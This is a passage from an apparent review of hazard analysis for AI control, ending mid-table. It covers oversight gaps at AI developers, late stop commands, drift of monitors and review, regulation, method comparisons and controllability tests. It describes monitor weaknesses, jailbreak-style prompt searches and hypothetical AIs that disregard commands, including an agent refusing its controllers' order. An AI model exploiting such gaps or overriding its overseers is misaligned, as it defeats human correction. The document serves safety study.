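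The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe day-to-day enforcement, such as access controls and code review, in some detail, but say much less about who sets the policies and coordinates the work. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
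- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Similarly, the sources describe how access controls, restricted environments, lists of permitted commands and automated tests of security-relevant code enforce policies, but not who writes those policies. Reviewers check changes to the code one at a time, so a long series of individually reasonable exceptions could weaken a policy without anyone assessing their combined effect.

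Five of the 21 relationships also have no feedback channel in the public record. Two of these involve the executive in charge of safety, who decides how far to scale up models and may approve temporary internal use before an audit is complete. The record does not show what information the executive receives before making either decision.

Carlucci and colleagues find an asymmetry in this power of approval, identifying a named controller who may expand deployment but none with authority to reduce it. Their own table weakens the contrast, because it describes the same executive's scaling decisions as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower but still important gap remains, because the documents say that the company can pause a model already in use but do not specify who may order the pause.

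None of this shows that a real developer lacks these controls. A company may have a duty officer with clear authority to stop every agent and never mention it in public. Carlucci and colleagues make the same point, and treat each gap as something for developers to disclose or explain. The generic developer also combines documents from several companies, so it may not match any of them exactly. For example, one company might name the responsible person and another might not.

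### Commands that arrive too late

The team's STPA analysis uses a simpler structure with three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the coding agent. They have seven commands between them, including "stop this instance", which both the engineer and the safety team can give. The analysis lists 22 unsafe control actions, including stopping an agent that is working normally, as it was for the hospital.

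The team emphasises the example of a stop command from the safety team that arrives after the AI has produced harmful output. This can happen even if every component works. The warning may wait in a queue, or the safety team may see it at once but need approval from several people before acting.

Where developers' public documents specify a figure, a person reviews a suspicious case roughly 30 minutes after the interaction ends. But agents may work for hours or a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change in the first minute of an eight-hour run, and the whole run counts as one interaction, a person might not see the change for eight and a half hours. Doubling the speed of review would save only 15 minutes, whereas checking the agent's work every hour would cut the longest delay to about an hour and a half.

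This calculation leaves out controls that act immediately. The generic developer has classifiers that block some risky actions during highly autonomous work, and people review code before it is merged into the shared codebase. The delay therefore matters most for harm that those checks miss or that doesn't pass through them.

Some of the links between commands and hazards are imprecise. The analysis links a late stop command to mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of an AI acting faster than its overseers, which seems the more obvious match. This may be because slow oversight causes the late command rather than resulting from it.

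To explain the unsafe control actions, the team used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified. A second instance of the model grouped the scenarios into broader types, and the final table contains 35:

| Where the problem lies | Types of scenario | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | Each team assumes that another is dealing with the problem |
| Feedback | 9 | A large volume of routine data buries the warning |
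| Path of the command | 7 | The command has to pass through another team |
| Controlled process | 9 | Other systems have already used the harmful output |

The even spread of scenarios across the four kinds means little, because the team asked for all four. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they call the resulting scenarios candidates. They do not rank the candidates, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the conditions arise.

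### Drift without a failure

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Analysts describe a system as a set of activities and record what starts each one, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what regulates it, and how much time it has. Two activities are coupled when one depends on what the other produces. The analysts then ask what would happen if several coupled activities were all slightly imprecise at once, though each stayed within its acceptable range.

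The coding agent's work involves four main activities: a developer assigns the task, the agent writes the code, reviewers accept it, and monitors check it. In the background, other teams provide computing infrastructure and set policies. These policies regulate all four main activities, so looser policies weaken every safeguard at once.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen over months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures of productivity and fatigue push them all toward weaker oversight, which makes this a gradual form of common cause failure. In an invented example, if review and monitoring each independently catch nine in ten harmful changes, one in a hundred gets past both. If each declines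 to eight in ten, four in a hundred get past both, though neither team would see a dramatic fall in its own results.

The team found three other patterns:

- *A new model.* The company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitors remain calibrated to its predecessor.
- *A codebase full of the agent's work.* The agent reads existing code before writing more. As its contributions accumulate, its habits also shape the tests and examples that people use to decide what is normal.
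- *Review guided by the agent's explanation.* The reviewer receives the code together with the agent's account of it, and may end up confirming the account without judging the code independently. Extra time would not necessarily help, since even a careful reviewer has read the explanation.

Hollnagel's method, FRAM, depends on observing how people actually work, but the team had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs. They discarded two others, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so an AI that deliberately worked against its controls would be outside its scope.

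### Causes sorted by part of the loop

Barrett and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. They compiled a general list of causes that analysts can use as prompts when they write loss scenarios for a particular system. The two studies are not fully independent, because Sean Fillingham worked on both. Their basic model is a single loop in which people control a process that contains an AI, and they describe 16 scenarios according to the part of the loop in which the problem arises:

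| Part of the loop | Scenarios | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision rules | 5 | Safety rules are missing, inadequate or too slow to apply; people relax them too soon, or depend on the AI too much to use them |
| The controller's process model | 6 | People are wrong about the AI's goals or capabilities, or do not notice that changed conditions have altered its behaviour |
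| The controlled process | 4 | The AI disregards some commands, perhaps because its goals differ from those intended |
| Actuators and sensors | 1 | The AI interferes with the check that a command comes from its real controller |

The table understates the role of feedback. Its last row has only one scenario because Barrett and colleagues placed misleading feedback from an AI under the controlled process. Errors in the process model are also often earlier failures of detection. In five of the six scenarios about the process model, tests or monitoring fail to reveal something. For instance, an AI may pursue an objective slightly different from the intended one, and the tests do not distinguish between the two.

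The sixth hazard is the reverse of the one with the full row in the developer's table. If people think an AI is more capable than it is, they may rely on it for a task it cannot do. Overestimating capability as a precaution is therefore dangerous when assigning work, even though it is safe when choosing safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues list the causes both by hazard and by AI characteristic. An analyst studying a particular system can start from a hazard and find the characteristics that might cause it. A regulator can start from a characteristic, such as the difficulty of understanding a model's internal workings, and see which failures it might lead to.

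The worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. They can then adjust the agent's instructions or take it out of operation.

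In some mundane scenarios, the controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, or take so long to approve an update that the plotters have changed their vocabulary. In a stranger one, the controllers order the agent to flag every use of a certain word. The agent predicts that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, and does not comply. The controllers have feedback and the power to act, but their process model is wrong. They notice the missing flags, assume that the agent is faulty and force the change through, which makes a real plot easier to miss.

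Samples are weak evidence about rare events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent leaves 100,000 conversations unflagged, five of which concern a real plot. If the controllers read 500 at random, they have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. The comparison with other sources is therefore valuable, particularly because it does not depend on the agent's own output.

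The example has only one hazard and one loss, so it can't test the claim that a system that cannot be governed or monitored carries every identified loss. It does show that an AI can be part of the system that detects a hazard in the outside world, so people have to monitor the AI too.

Barrett and colleagues also discuss how control can decay before anything goes wrong. Drawing on Leveson, they describe organisations that grow complacent after a quiet period, and controllers whose understanding of a system is out of date. People may take the absence of accidents as proof that a safety rule was unnecessary, when they were only lucky. The weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them together, and investigators who fix only what triggered it leave the other weaknesses in place. Regular audits and formal reviews of each change can reveal the decay earlier, and having neither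 is itself a warning sign.

The framework excludes several situations that matter to AI developers. It covers systems in operation but not their design and development. It also omits management and regulators as controllers, malicious people, interactions between agents in different systems, and loops in which an AI is the controller or assists a human controller. Five of the 15 controllers in the generic developer's STECA structure are AI systems, such as monitors and code reviewers, and several others are managers or automated mechanisms. The simple loop leaves out all three kinds, so applying the framework to this developer would require further lists of causes.

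Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one might at least persuade its designers not to build it.

### What the rules require

The human oversight article of the EU's AI Act is the legal text closest to these definitions of control. It requires that people be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be made aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, which is the weakness behind several of the scenarios above. But the article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants, and a developer's internal coding agent would not ordinarily be one. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August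 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later.

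California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of these risks to the state, normally every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger to life is imminent. The law defines catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or injured and the value of property destroyed, which are losses to society that the six-item list leaves out.

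The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the government's AI task force on the accord's first deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, by 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each will also announce by then how it plans to introduce internal controls, partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The task force had already told developers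 in October to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

These rules address some of the gaps in the generic developer's structure, but leave others open:

| Gap in the public record | Nearest rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named to assess catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 requires the assessment | Whether the public can see who carries it out |
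| Nobody named to report incidents | SB 53 sets deadlines; the US task force also wants reports | How an incident inside the company reaches the person who must report it |
| Nobody named to pause a model in use | The accord requires an internal safety team | Whether that team may stop a model |
| Safeguards may drift out of calibration | The accord requires an external auditor and minimum standards | What the auditor may inspect, and how often |

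Carlucci and colleagues argue that a published framework can show whether a control exists, but not whether it still works six months later. To track whether controls still work, they recommend regularly reporting how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to intervene after an alert, how many agent-written changes each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. Because some of these figures would help an attacker if published in full, Carlucci and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and showing an auditor the complete data in confidence.

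The accord's external auditors could fill that role if the companies gave them the data. As of 6 December 2026, none of the deadlines had arrived. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

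## Comparisons of hazard analysis methods and interviews with practitioners

An auditor examining a company's safeguards needs a method of looking for hazards, and STPA is one of several. It directs analysts to commands and feedback, so it should be good at revealing gaps in either. Engineers have tested this by applying STPA and older methods to the same systems, and researchers have asked people who work on learned systems whether they would use any of these methods.

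### What each method treats as a failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts list what each component or step has to do and ask how it could go wrong. They score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection from 1 to 10, usually giving a higher detection score to failures that are harder to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number, which Berger adds to STPA. A failure that scores 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for detection gets 216. A clear warning light that cut the detection score to 2 would reduce the product to 48.

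FMEA considers detection, but only for one failure at a time. If a single monitor watches for 20 failures, all 20 can have good detection scores even though they share a weakness. An analyst who lists the monitor as a component may find that weakness, but still has to trace its effect on the rows for the 20 failures it watches for.

In fault tree analysis, analysts start from one unwanted event, such as train doors opening between stations, and ask what could cause it. They repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events, usually a broken component or a human error. The tree shows which combinations of basic events are enough to cause the unwanted event. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts instead consider deviations, such as too much pressure or no flow.

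STPA looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular context, which can occur even when every component is working. The older methods can capture some of these cases too. For example, the fault tree for the Mars Polar Lander included the false touchdown signal that probably destroyed the lander. The methods differ mainly in what they prompt analysts to look for.

### Several methods, one system

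In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson describes five comparisons on real systems. Two involve event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes.

| System | Other methods | What the STPA analysts found |
|---|---|---|
| US missile defence | Standard methods, already complete | Enough new flaws to delay deployment by six months |
| Japanese cargo spacecraft | A fault tree that NASA required | Everything in the fault tree, and more |
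| New air traffic procedure | The official fault and event trees | Every cause in the official analysis, and many more |
| Nuclear plant design | Fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA and others | A real accident that no other method revealed |
| Blood gas analyser | FMEA | 175 scenarios, against 75 |

The nuclear comparison was the best designed. The Electric Power Research Institute in the US had experts in each method analyse the same plant design. None of the experts knew that an accident had already happened with that design, and only the STPA analysis included a scenario for it. Every method had the same opportunity to identify the accident, but a single accident can't show how often one method would outperform the others.

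A team spent a year on the original FMEA of a blood gas analyser, a medical device, and missed the scenario that later led to its recall. One person using STPA took two weeks and found 175 scenarios, nine of which led to the hazardous behaviour behind the recall.

This comparison was less fair to the older method. Problems the original team caught were probably fixed before the device went on sale, so the recall was likely to involve something they had missed. Leveson does not say whether the STPA analyst already knew about the recall, or whether the 175 scenarios include all of the original 75. The two totals may be counts of different things. If every hazardous behaviour had nine scenarios, as this one did, 175 scenarios would describe only about 19 behaviours.

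Leveson argues that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. The spacecraft and air traffic results fit that claim, but we would expect the same results if the STPA analysts had read the earlier analyses, and Leveson does not say whether they had. Leveson and Thomas also co-wrote the papers on both systems, and the blood gas analysis was a master's thesis at MIT, where they work.

In the missile defence analysis, two people spent three months on one hazard, an inadvertent launch. They found missing cases in the software requirements and subtle errors in the timing of messages, often in scenarios where every component worked as intended. A six-month delay is expensive, so the people responsible for the system must have thought at least some of these flaws were serious. The result therefore does not depend on how many flaws were found.

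Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report a test sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration that compared the work of separate teams. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They saw which problems had emerged in service only after their analysis, and the teams that used the standard methods had not known about these problems either. According to the report, the STPA participants found real flaws that the other teams had missed.

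The participants could not work backwards from the answers unless they recognised the systems. However, the standard teams had not known about the in-service problems, so these problems could count against the standard methods but hardly in their favour. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but those problems were already well known by then.

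Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also worked with three others on a 2023 comparison of STPA with HAZOP, which MIT's list of STPA publications describes as blind. Blinding stops analysts from working towards a known answer, but the organisers still choose which systems and problems to test.

Results also depend on the analyst. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, acknowledged that STPA had no formal structure at the time and that people applied it ad hoc. The five comparisons in the primer date from around then or earlier, so their results probably depended more on individual skill than those of a modern analysis would. Researchers would need several teams for each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. If different STPA teams found anywhere from 60 to 180 scenarios in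 the same device, a single result of 175 against 75 would be weak evidence of a difference between methods.

*Beyond the ML Model* applies both FMEA and STPA to an image generator. The same three authors used both methods, so the study is not a head-to-head comparison. They report that both methods can reveal social and ethical hazards, though neither was designed for this. They found hazards in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams. This suggests that the choice between FMEA and STPA may matter less than whether the analysis includes the people and systems around the model.

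### Google's pilot and its aftermath

Google's pilot of STPA comes closer than the other comparisons to measuring the losses prevented, which matters because a longer list of hazards does not always mean fewer losses. Tim Falzone of Google and Thomas reported on the pilot in 2021, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* summarises the result. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a Google service. If they had done the analysis at the outset, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

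Incidents are a better measure than scenarios because they happened. But the figure is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and it assumes that engineers would have recognised each defect as important and fixed it in time. It is also hard to interpret without the total number of major incidents, since preventing four out of five would be far more impressive than preventing four out of 50.

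Google has since used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report that these analyses took weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. Some of those scenarios might never have caused one.

They also describe an outage from 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a much too low figure for one critical service. Working as designed, it calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

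People had the power to cancel the cut and weeks in which to do it, but nobody knew about it. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same outage, but says there were signs of the coming change that no engineer was monitoring. The difference affects the remedy, because Google had to build a warning if none existed, or make someone responsible for reading it if one did.

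Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, finds that most developers design commands thoughtfully but spend little or no time on feedback. In one Google control structure with only four boxes, the analysts immediately saw that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions. If this is typical of software, detection failures are common as well as dangerous. However, such cases may not be representative, because Holthaus uses them partly to persuade engineers to learn STPA.

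Google has found it difficult to spread STPA. Its instructors struggled to teach people in two days how to draw a useful control structure, especially how much detail to leave out. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most who attended enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems.

Leveson describes STPA as much quicker than the older methods, while many developers consider it slow. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small project in which two facilitators and the owner of a training programme needed only about 50 hours in total, spread over four months. They called the results accurate but not exhaustive. Access to an experienced facilitator may explain the disagreement about speed, since such a person can work quickly, but a company that has none must first train or hire one.

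### What practitioners do and what stops them

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of learned systems at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

The practitioners interviewed did not share a definition of risk. Some looked for harm to users or society, others for breaches of their company's AI principles, and a few for violations of human rights. Most assessments began with reading about similar technologies and brainstorming what could go wrong. Engineers tested accuracy and compared results across groups of people, while managers reviewed how product teams worked. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews.

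Several of the practitioners' difficulties were failures of detection or control. After a product's release, they had no rigorous way to find social harms and relied on reports from users, journalists or outside auditors. Those who did identify a problem could not always get it fixed, because the decision was up to a product team with an incentive to launch. It was also not always clear who was responsible for checking a component, such as a dataset that several products shared.

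The interviewer then introduced each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with participants for ten minutes. Participants liked the structure of both methods. FMEA was more familiar, but they found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions. FMEA also requires estimates of likelihood, and one researcher said that nobody could tell whether some future harms were 10 or 90 per cent likely.

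STPA appealed to many because it begins with stakeholders and what they could lose, but some doubted that loops of commands and feedback could represent social relationships accurately. One researcher found it very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA's second step requires. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use such methods.

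Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it, but that evidence may have to come from trials inside companies like their own.

These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, who did not have time to assess the loss scenarios step. Rismani and colleagues also cite a more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies predate ChatGPT and the recent laws on frontier AI, so practice at these companies has probably changed.

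The aviation specialists in Thomas and Van Houdt's project also describe a disincentive to use more powerful methods. A manufacturer that uses one may discover new safety concerns, and certification may take longer if it shares them. A competitor that didn't look for such concerns avoids the delay. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by requiring every company to use a method of similar strength. The same problem could also affect AI companies facing outside audits.

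### Analyses written with the help of software

Software can do some of the work and make results depend less on the analyst. *An STPA Primer* describes how to do this with fixed rules. For a controller that opens a train's doors, analysts list four facts: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the doors line up with the platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Each has two possible values, so a table of the contexts in which the controller might fail to open the doors has 16 rows. If the train is moving, leaving the doors closed creates no hazard whatever the other facts are, so one row can replace eight. Similar simplifications reduce the table to six rows.

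For larger tables, analysts write general rules and a program applies them to every context. The program can also report conflicting rules and contexts that no rule covers, but it checks only the facts and values that the analysts have listed. If they describe doors as open or closed, no row will cover a partly open door. The technique therefore suits train doors much better than an agent that reads free text.

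A language model can suggest hazards that nobody has listed, but its suggestions may not be complete. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and found that the model could cover all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The model merged the hazards into 50, with people supervising the level of detail. Hong and colleagues would not have anticipated one of these hazards, which was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions.

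Much of the work then shifts from writing to checking. Checking the 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Even the merged list is about five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

Such a broad list of losses also makes it harder to show that losing control or detection creates exposure to every one of them. One of the 145 losses is a lack of personalisation. The chatbot can give everyone the same recommendations because nobody built personalisation into it, even if its developers control and monitor it perfectly, so losing control would not create the exposure to this loss.

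Hong and colleagues treat the language model inside the chatbot as unreliable and look for controls outside it. These controls can prevent a hazard, make it less likely, lower the chance that it causes a loss, or reduce the size of the loss. For three of the hazards, they used GPT-4o to suggest designs, including forms for user feedback, a monitoring dashboard with automatic alerts, and an easy way for users to withdraw consent to data collection.

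They then applied the later steps of STPA to the new design and found a weakness in the monitoring. The dashboard would have supplied the missing information, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly, recognise problems, or keep paying attention after too many alerts.

This single example shows that a language model can produce a long and sometimes surprising list of hazards, but not how many important ones it omits. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and might omit fewer. Researchers could find out by repeating the nuclear comparison with a language model as one of the analysts. Keeping the model blind would be harder, because its training data might include a report on the accident. Researchers would need an accident that happened after the training data ended, or one that never became public.

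## Experiments on whether generative models can be steered

A hazard analysis can show that an operator needs to be able to steer a chatbot away from dangerous advice, but not whether the chatbot will respond to steering. Kalman's tests can't settle this either, because they require matrices that nobody can write down for a language model. Researchers have therefore begun to measure controllability directly, by sending models many inputs and recording the outputs.

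### A conversation as a control process

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a control process that advances one turn at a time. The state is first the opening text, then the model's latest reply. The input is whatever a user or designer can vary, usually the next message. The dynamics are the model, which turns the conversation so far into another reply. The measured output is a number or category computed from that reply, such as its length or a formality score from a second model.

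The reachable set of a starting state contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce from there in a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting state. Suppose a chatbot can write replies of one to four sentences, and its conversations have three possible openings. After the first opening, users can get a reply of any length. After the second opening they can get only two, three or four sentences, and after the third opening only one, two or three. The controllable set then contains replies of two and three sentences.

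If outputs had to be reachable from every starting state, a single starting state could leave the set empty, so Cheng and colleagues relax the definition. Their α-controllable set contains the outputs reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting states. If α is 0.1, an output still counts even if it can't be reached from a tenth of them. They also divide continuous measurements into bins, because a model writes in discrete symbols and may have no reply with a formality of exactly one third, though it may have one that is close enough.

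The definition requires only that a suitable input exists, so an output counts as controllable even if the user doesn't know how to get it. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure separately how closely outputs match requests.

### How many samples are enough

To estimate a reachable set, they draw random inputs, run the conversation and note the bins in which the outputs land. They disregard any bin that a random input hits with probability less than p. For a bin with probability p, all m samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If there are N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen error δ_R requires

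m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)).

To estimate the controllable set, they repeat the process for k starting states and keep the bins that turn up for all of them. A bin that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of the states survives with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Let ε be the tolerated weight of wrongly kept bins, and δ_C the permitted chance of exceeding it. The second bound is

k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α),

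and the overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

With ten bins, p = 0.05, δ_R = 0.001, α = 0.1, and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the first bound is log(0.0001)/log(0.95), or 179.6, so each starting state requires 180 samples. The second is log(0.0025)/log(0.9), or 56.9, so the test requires 57 starting states. The total is 10,260 conversations, and the confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90 per cent.

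The error probability for each starting state has to be this small because all 57 estimates must be correct at once. If it were 0.05, the overall confidence would be 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 per cent. Reducing the error probability fiftyfold only raises the number of samples from 104 to 180, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_R.

Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate includes everything that belongs in the α-controllable set, but this appears to be a mistake. When α is 0.1, an output reachable from 95 per cent of starting states belongs in the set, but it will be reachable from all 57 sampled states, as the estimate requires, only about 5 per cent of the time. The test is therefore stricter than the definition of α-controllability, and a model that fails it may still respond to control from the great majority of starting states. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso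 and Pavone (2026) describe a version that keeps any output bin reached from at least 1 − α of the sampled states, which would reduce the problem.

### What small models could do

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three language models for a story with a stated degree of formality, such as 25.65 per cent. If the story missed the target, they told the model in the next message the requested and measured figures and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The models were SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, each with three to four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

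None of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. When the first message also contained five example sentences with their scores, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM still did not. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples worked better than five turns of corrections without them. For SmolLM, the five turns of corrections worked better, so an operator can't assume that a technique that steers one model will steer another.

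The corrections often failed to bring a model closer to its target. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen for an answer that was 96.31 per cent formal. Its first four answers scored between 99.62 and 99.72. Qwen was told each time that the answer was too formal, but its fifth answer repeated the second word for word. It did better with a target of 25.65 per cent, scoring 12.27 and then 25.24. Qwen usually copied the example nearest to the requested score and changed a few words. This may explain why it struggled at 96.31, where the nearest example was labelled 100 per cent formal.

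Across versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable set grew with model size, but the match between request and result stopped improving much after about four billion. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while answers chosen at random would miss by about 0.33.

Success on one task did not predict success on another. When the task was to write sentences with a given average word length, between two and ten letters, Gemma's controllable set covered 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM's 18 per cent and Qwen's only 7 per cent. Qwen often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. But when the task was to produce an odd or even number, only Qwen was fully controllable. SmolLM usually gave the right kind of number, but failed from a few starting states. A test of average accuracy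 would not have revealed these failures, which a safety engineer has good reason to care about.

Image generators had similar trouble. The researchers asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, and tested 80 kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Position was harder, and the models tended to put the object in the centre regardless of where the prompt asked for it.

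The strangest result was that two of the image models could produce every level of colour saturation, and so passed the formal test, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the one requested. They resemble a car that can turn in any direction but whose steering wheel positions are scrambled. A driver with a complete table of the positions could steer it, but it would not be safe. An operator who has to act quickly needs predictable responses as much as a large controllable set.

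These tasks are far simpler than anything in the hazard lists, and the models are small. The guarantees also apply only to the inputs, starting states and measurement that the researchers chose, so anyone who writes different prompts or replaces the model that scores formality has to run the test again. Given the trend with size, frontier models would probably do much better at formality, but the trend was measured only up to 14 billion parameters, and it is not evidence about whether frontier models can be kept away from a hazard.

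### Safe outputs, unsafe outputs

If inputs can drive a model to any output, they can also drive it to hazardous ones. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues showed how far short prompts can push a language model. They searched for a few tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue with a chosen token. With at most ten added tokens, they could produce the passage's real next token at least 97 per cent of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85 per cent of the time. For targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46 per cent of the time with Falcon-7b. These are minimum figures, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

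In some cases, prompts of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. So even if a model almost never produces an output by itself, that is little protection against someone who wants that output. Operators and attackers can also use the same method to find prompts that steer a model. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a search method that Zou and colleagues had invented to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

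They also proved that some outputs are unreachable, which would be the ideal kind of safety result. However, the proof covers only a single attention layer, the part of a network in which tokens exchange information. The limit it sets also loosens in proportion to prompt length, so it protects less against longer prompts.

For safety, hazardous outputs should therefore be unreachable, or else the operator should be able to get the system out of the hazardous state before a loss occurs. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into just two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would need too many samples. With two bins and the other settings as before, each starting state needs 149 samples. A designer could then run two tests with different inputs:

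| Question | Starting states | Inputs | Result the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone produce an unsafe output? | Ordinary conversations | Users' and attackers' messages | The unsafe bin is in none of the reachable sets |
| Can the operator recover? | Conversations that have already gone wrong | The operator's corrections | The safe bin is in the controllable set |

The controllable set would be misleading on the first question because it excludes an unsafe output that is reachable from 56 of 57 starting states but not from the other one. The designer therefore has to inspect each reachable set separately. Even if none of the 57 sets contains an unsafe output, such outputs could still be reachable from up to about 5 per cent of starting states, at 95 per cent confidence.

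The threshold p is a more serious weakness, because the method ignores rare outputs by design. If one random message in a hundred produces an unsafe reply, 149 samples will miss the problem 22 per cent of the time, and a chatbot that writes 100,000 replies a day would produce about 1,000 unsafe ones. Lowering p to one in a million would take about 7.6 million samples for each starting state. Attackers also don't choose messages at random. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 18 billion billion possible four-token prompts, and random sampling would almost never find the few that a deliberate search can.

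The second test is more practical because the operator chooses the corrections and can practise them. But as with the hospital's misdirected letter, returning to the safe bin doesn't undo a disclosure.

### Feedback controllers inside the model

Prompting acts on a model from outside, between replies. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose adding feedback controllers that act while the model is generating a reply. Training also provides feedback, and Nosrati and colleagues describe training on human preferences as a control loop. But training ends before people use the model, and Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that it cannot cover every situation in which safety depends on context.

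They divide the model's operation into four processes, each nested inside the next and faster than it:

| Process | What changes at each step | What a controller could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Position in the text that the model is reading | How much each token draws on earlier ones |
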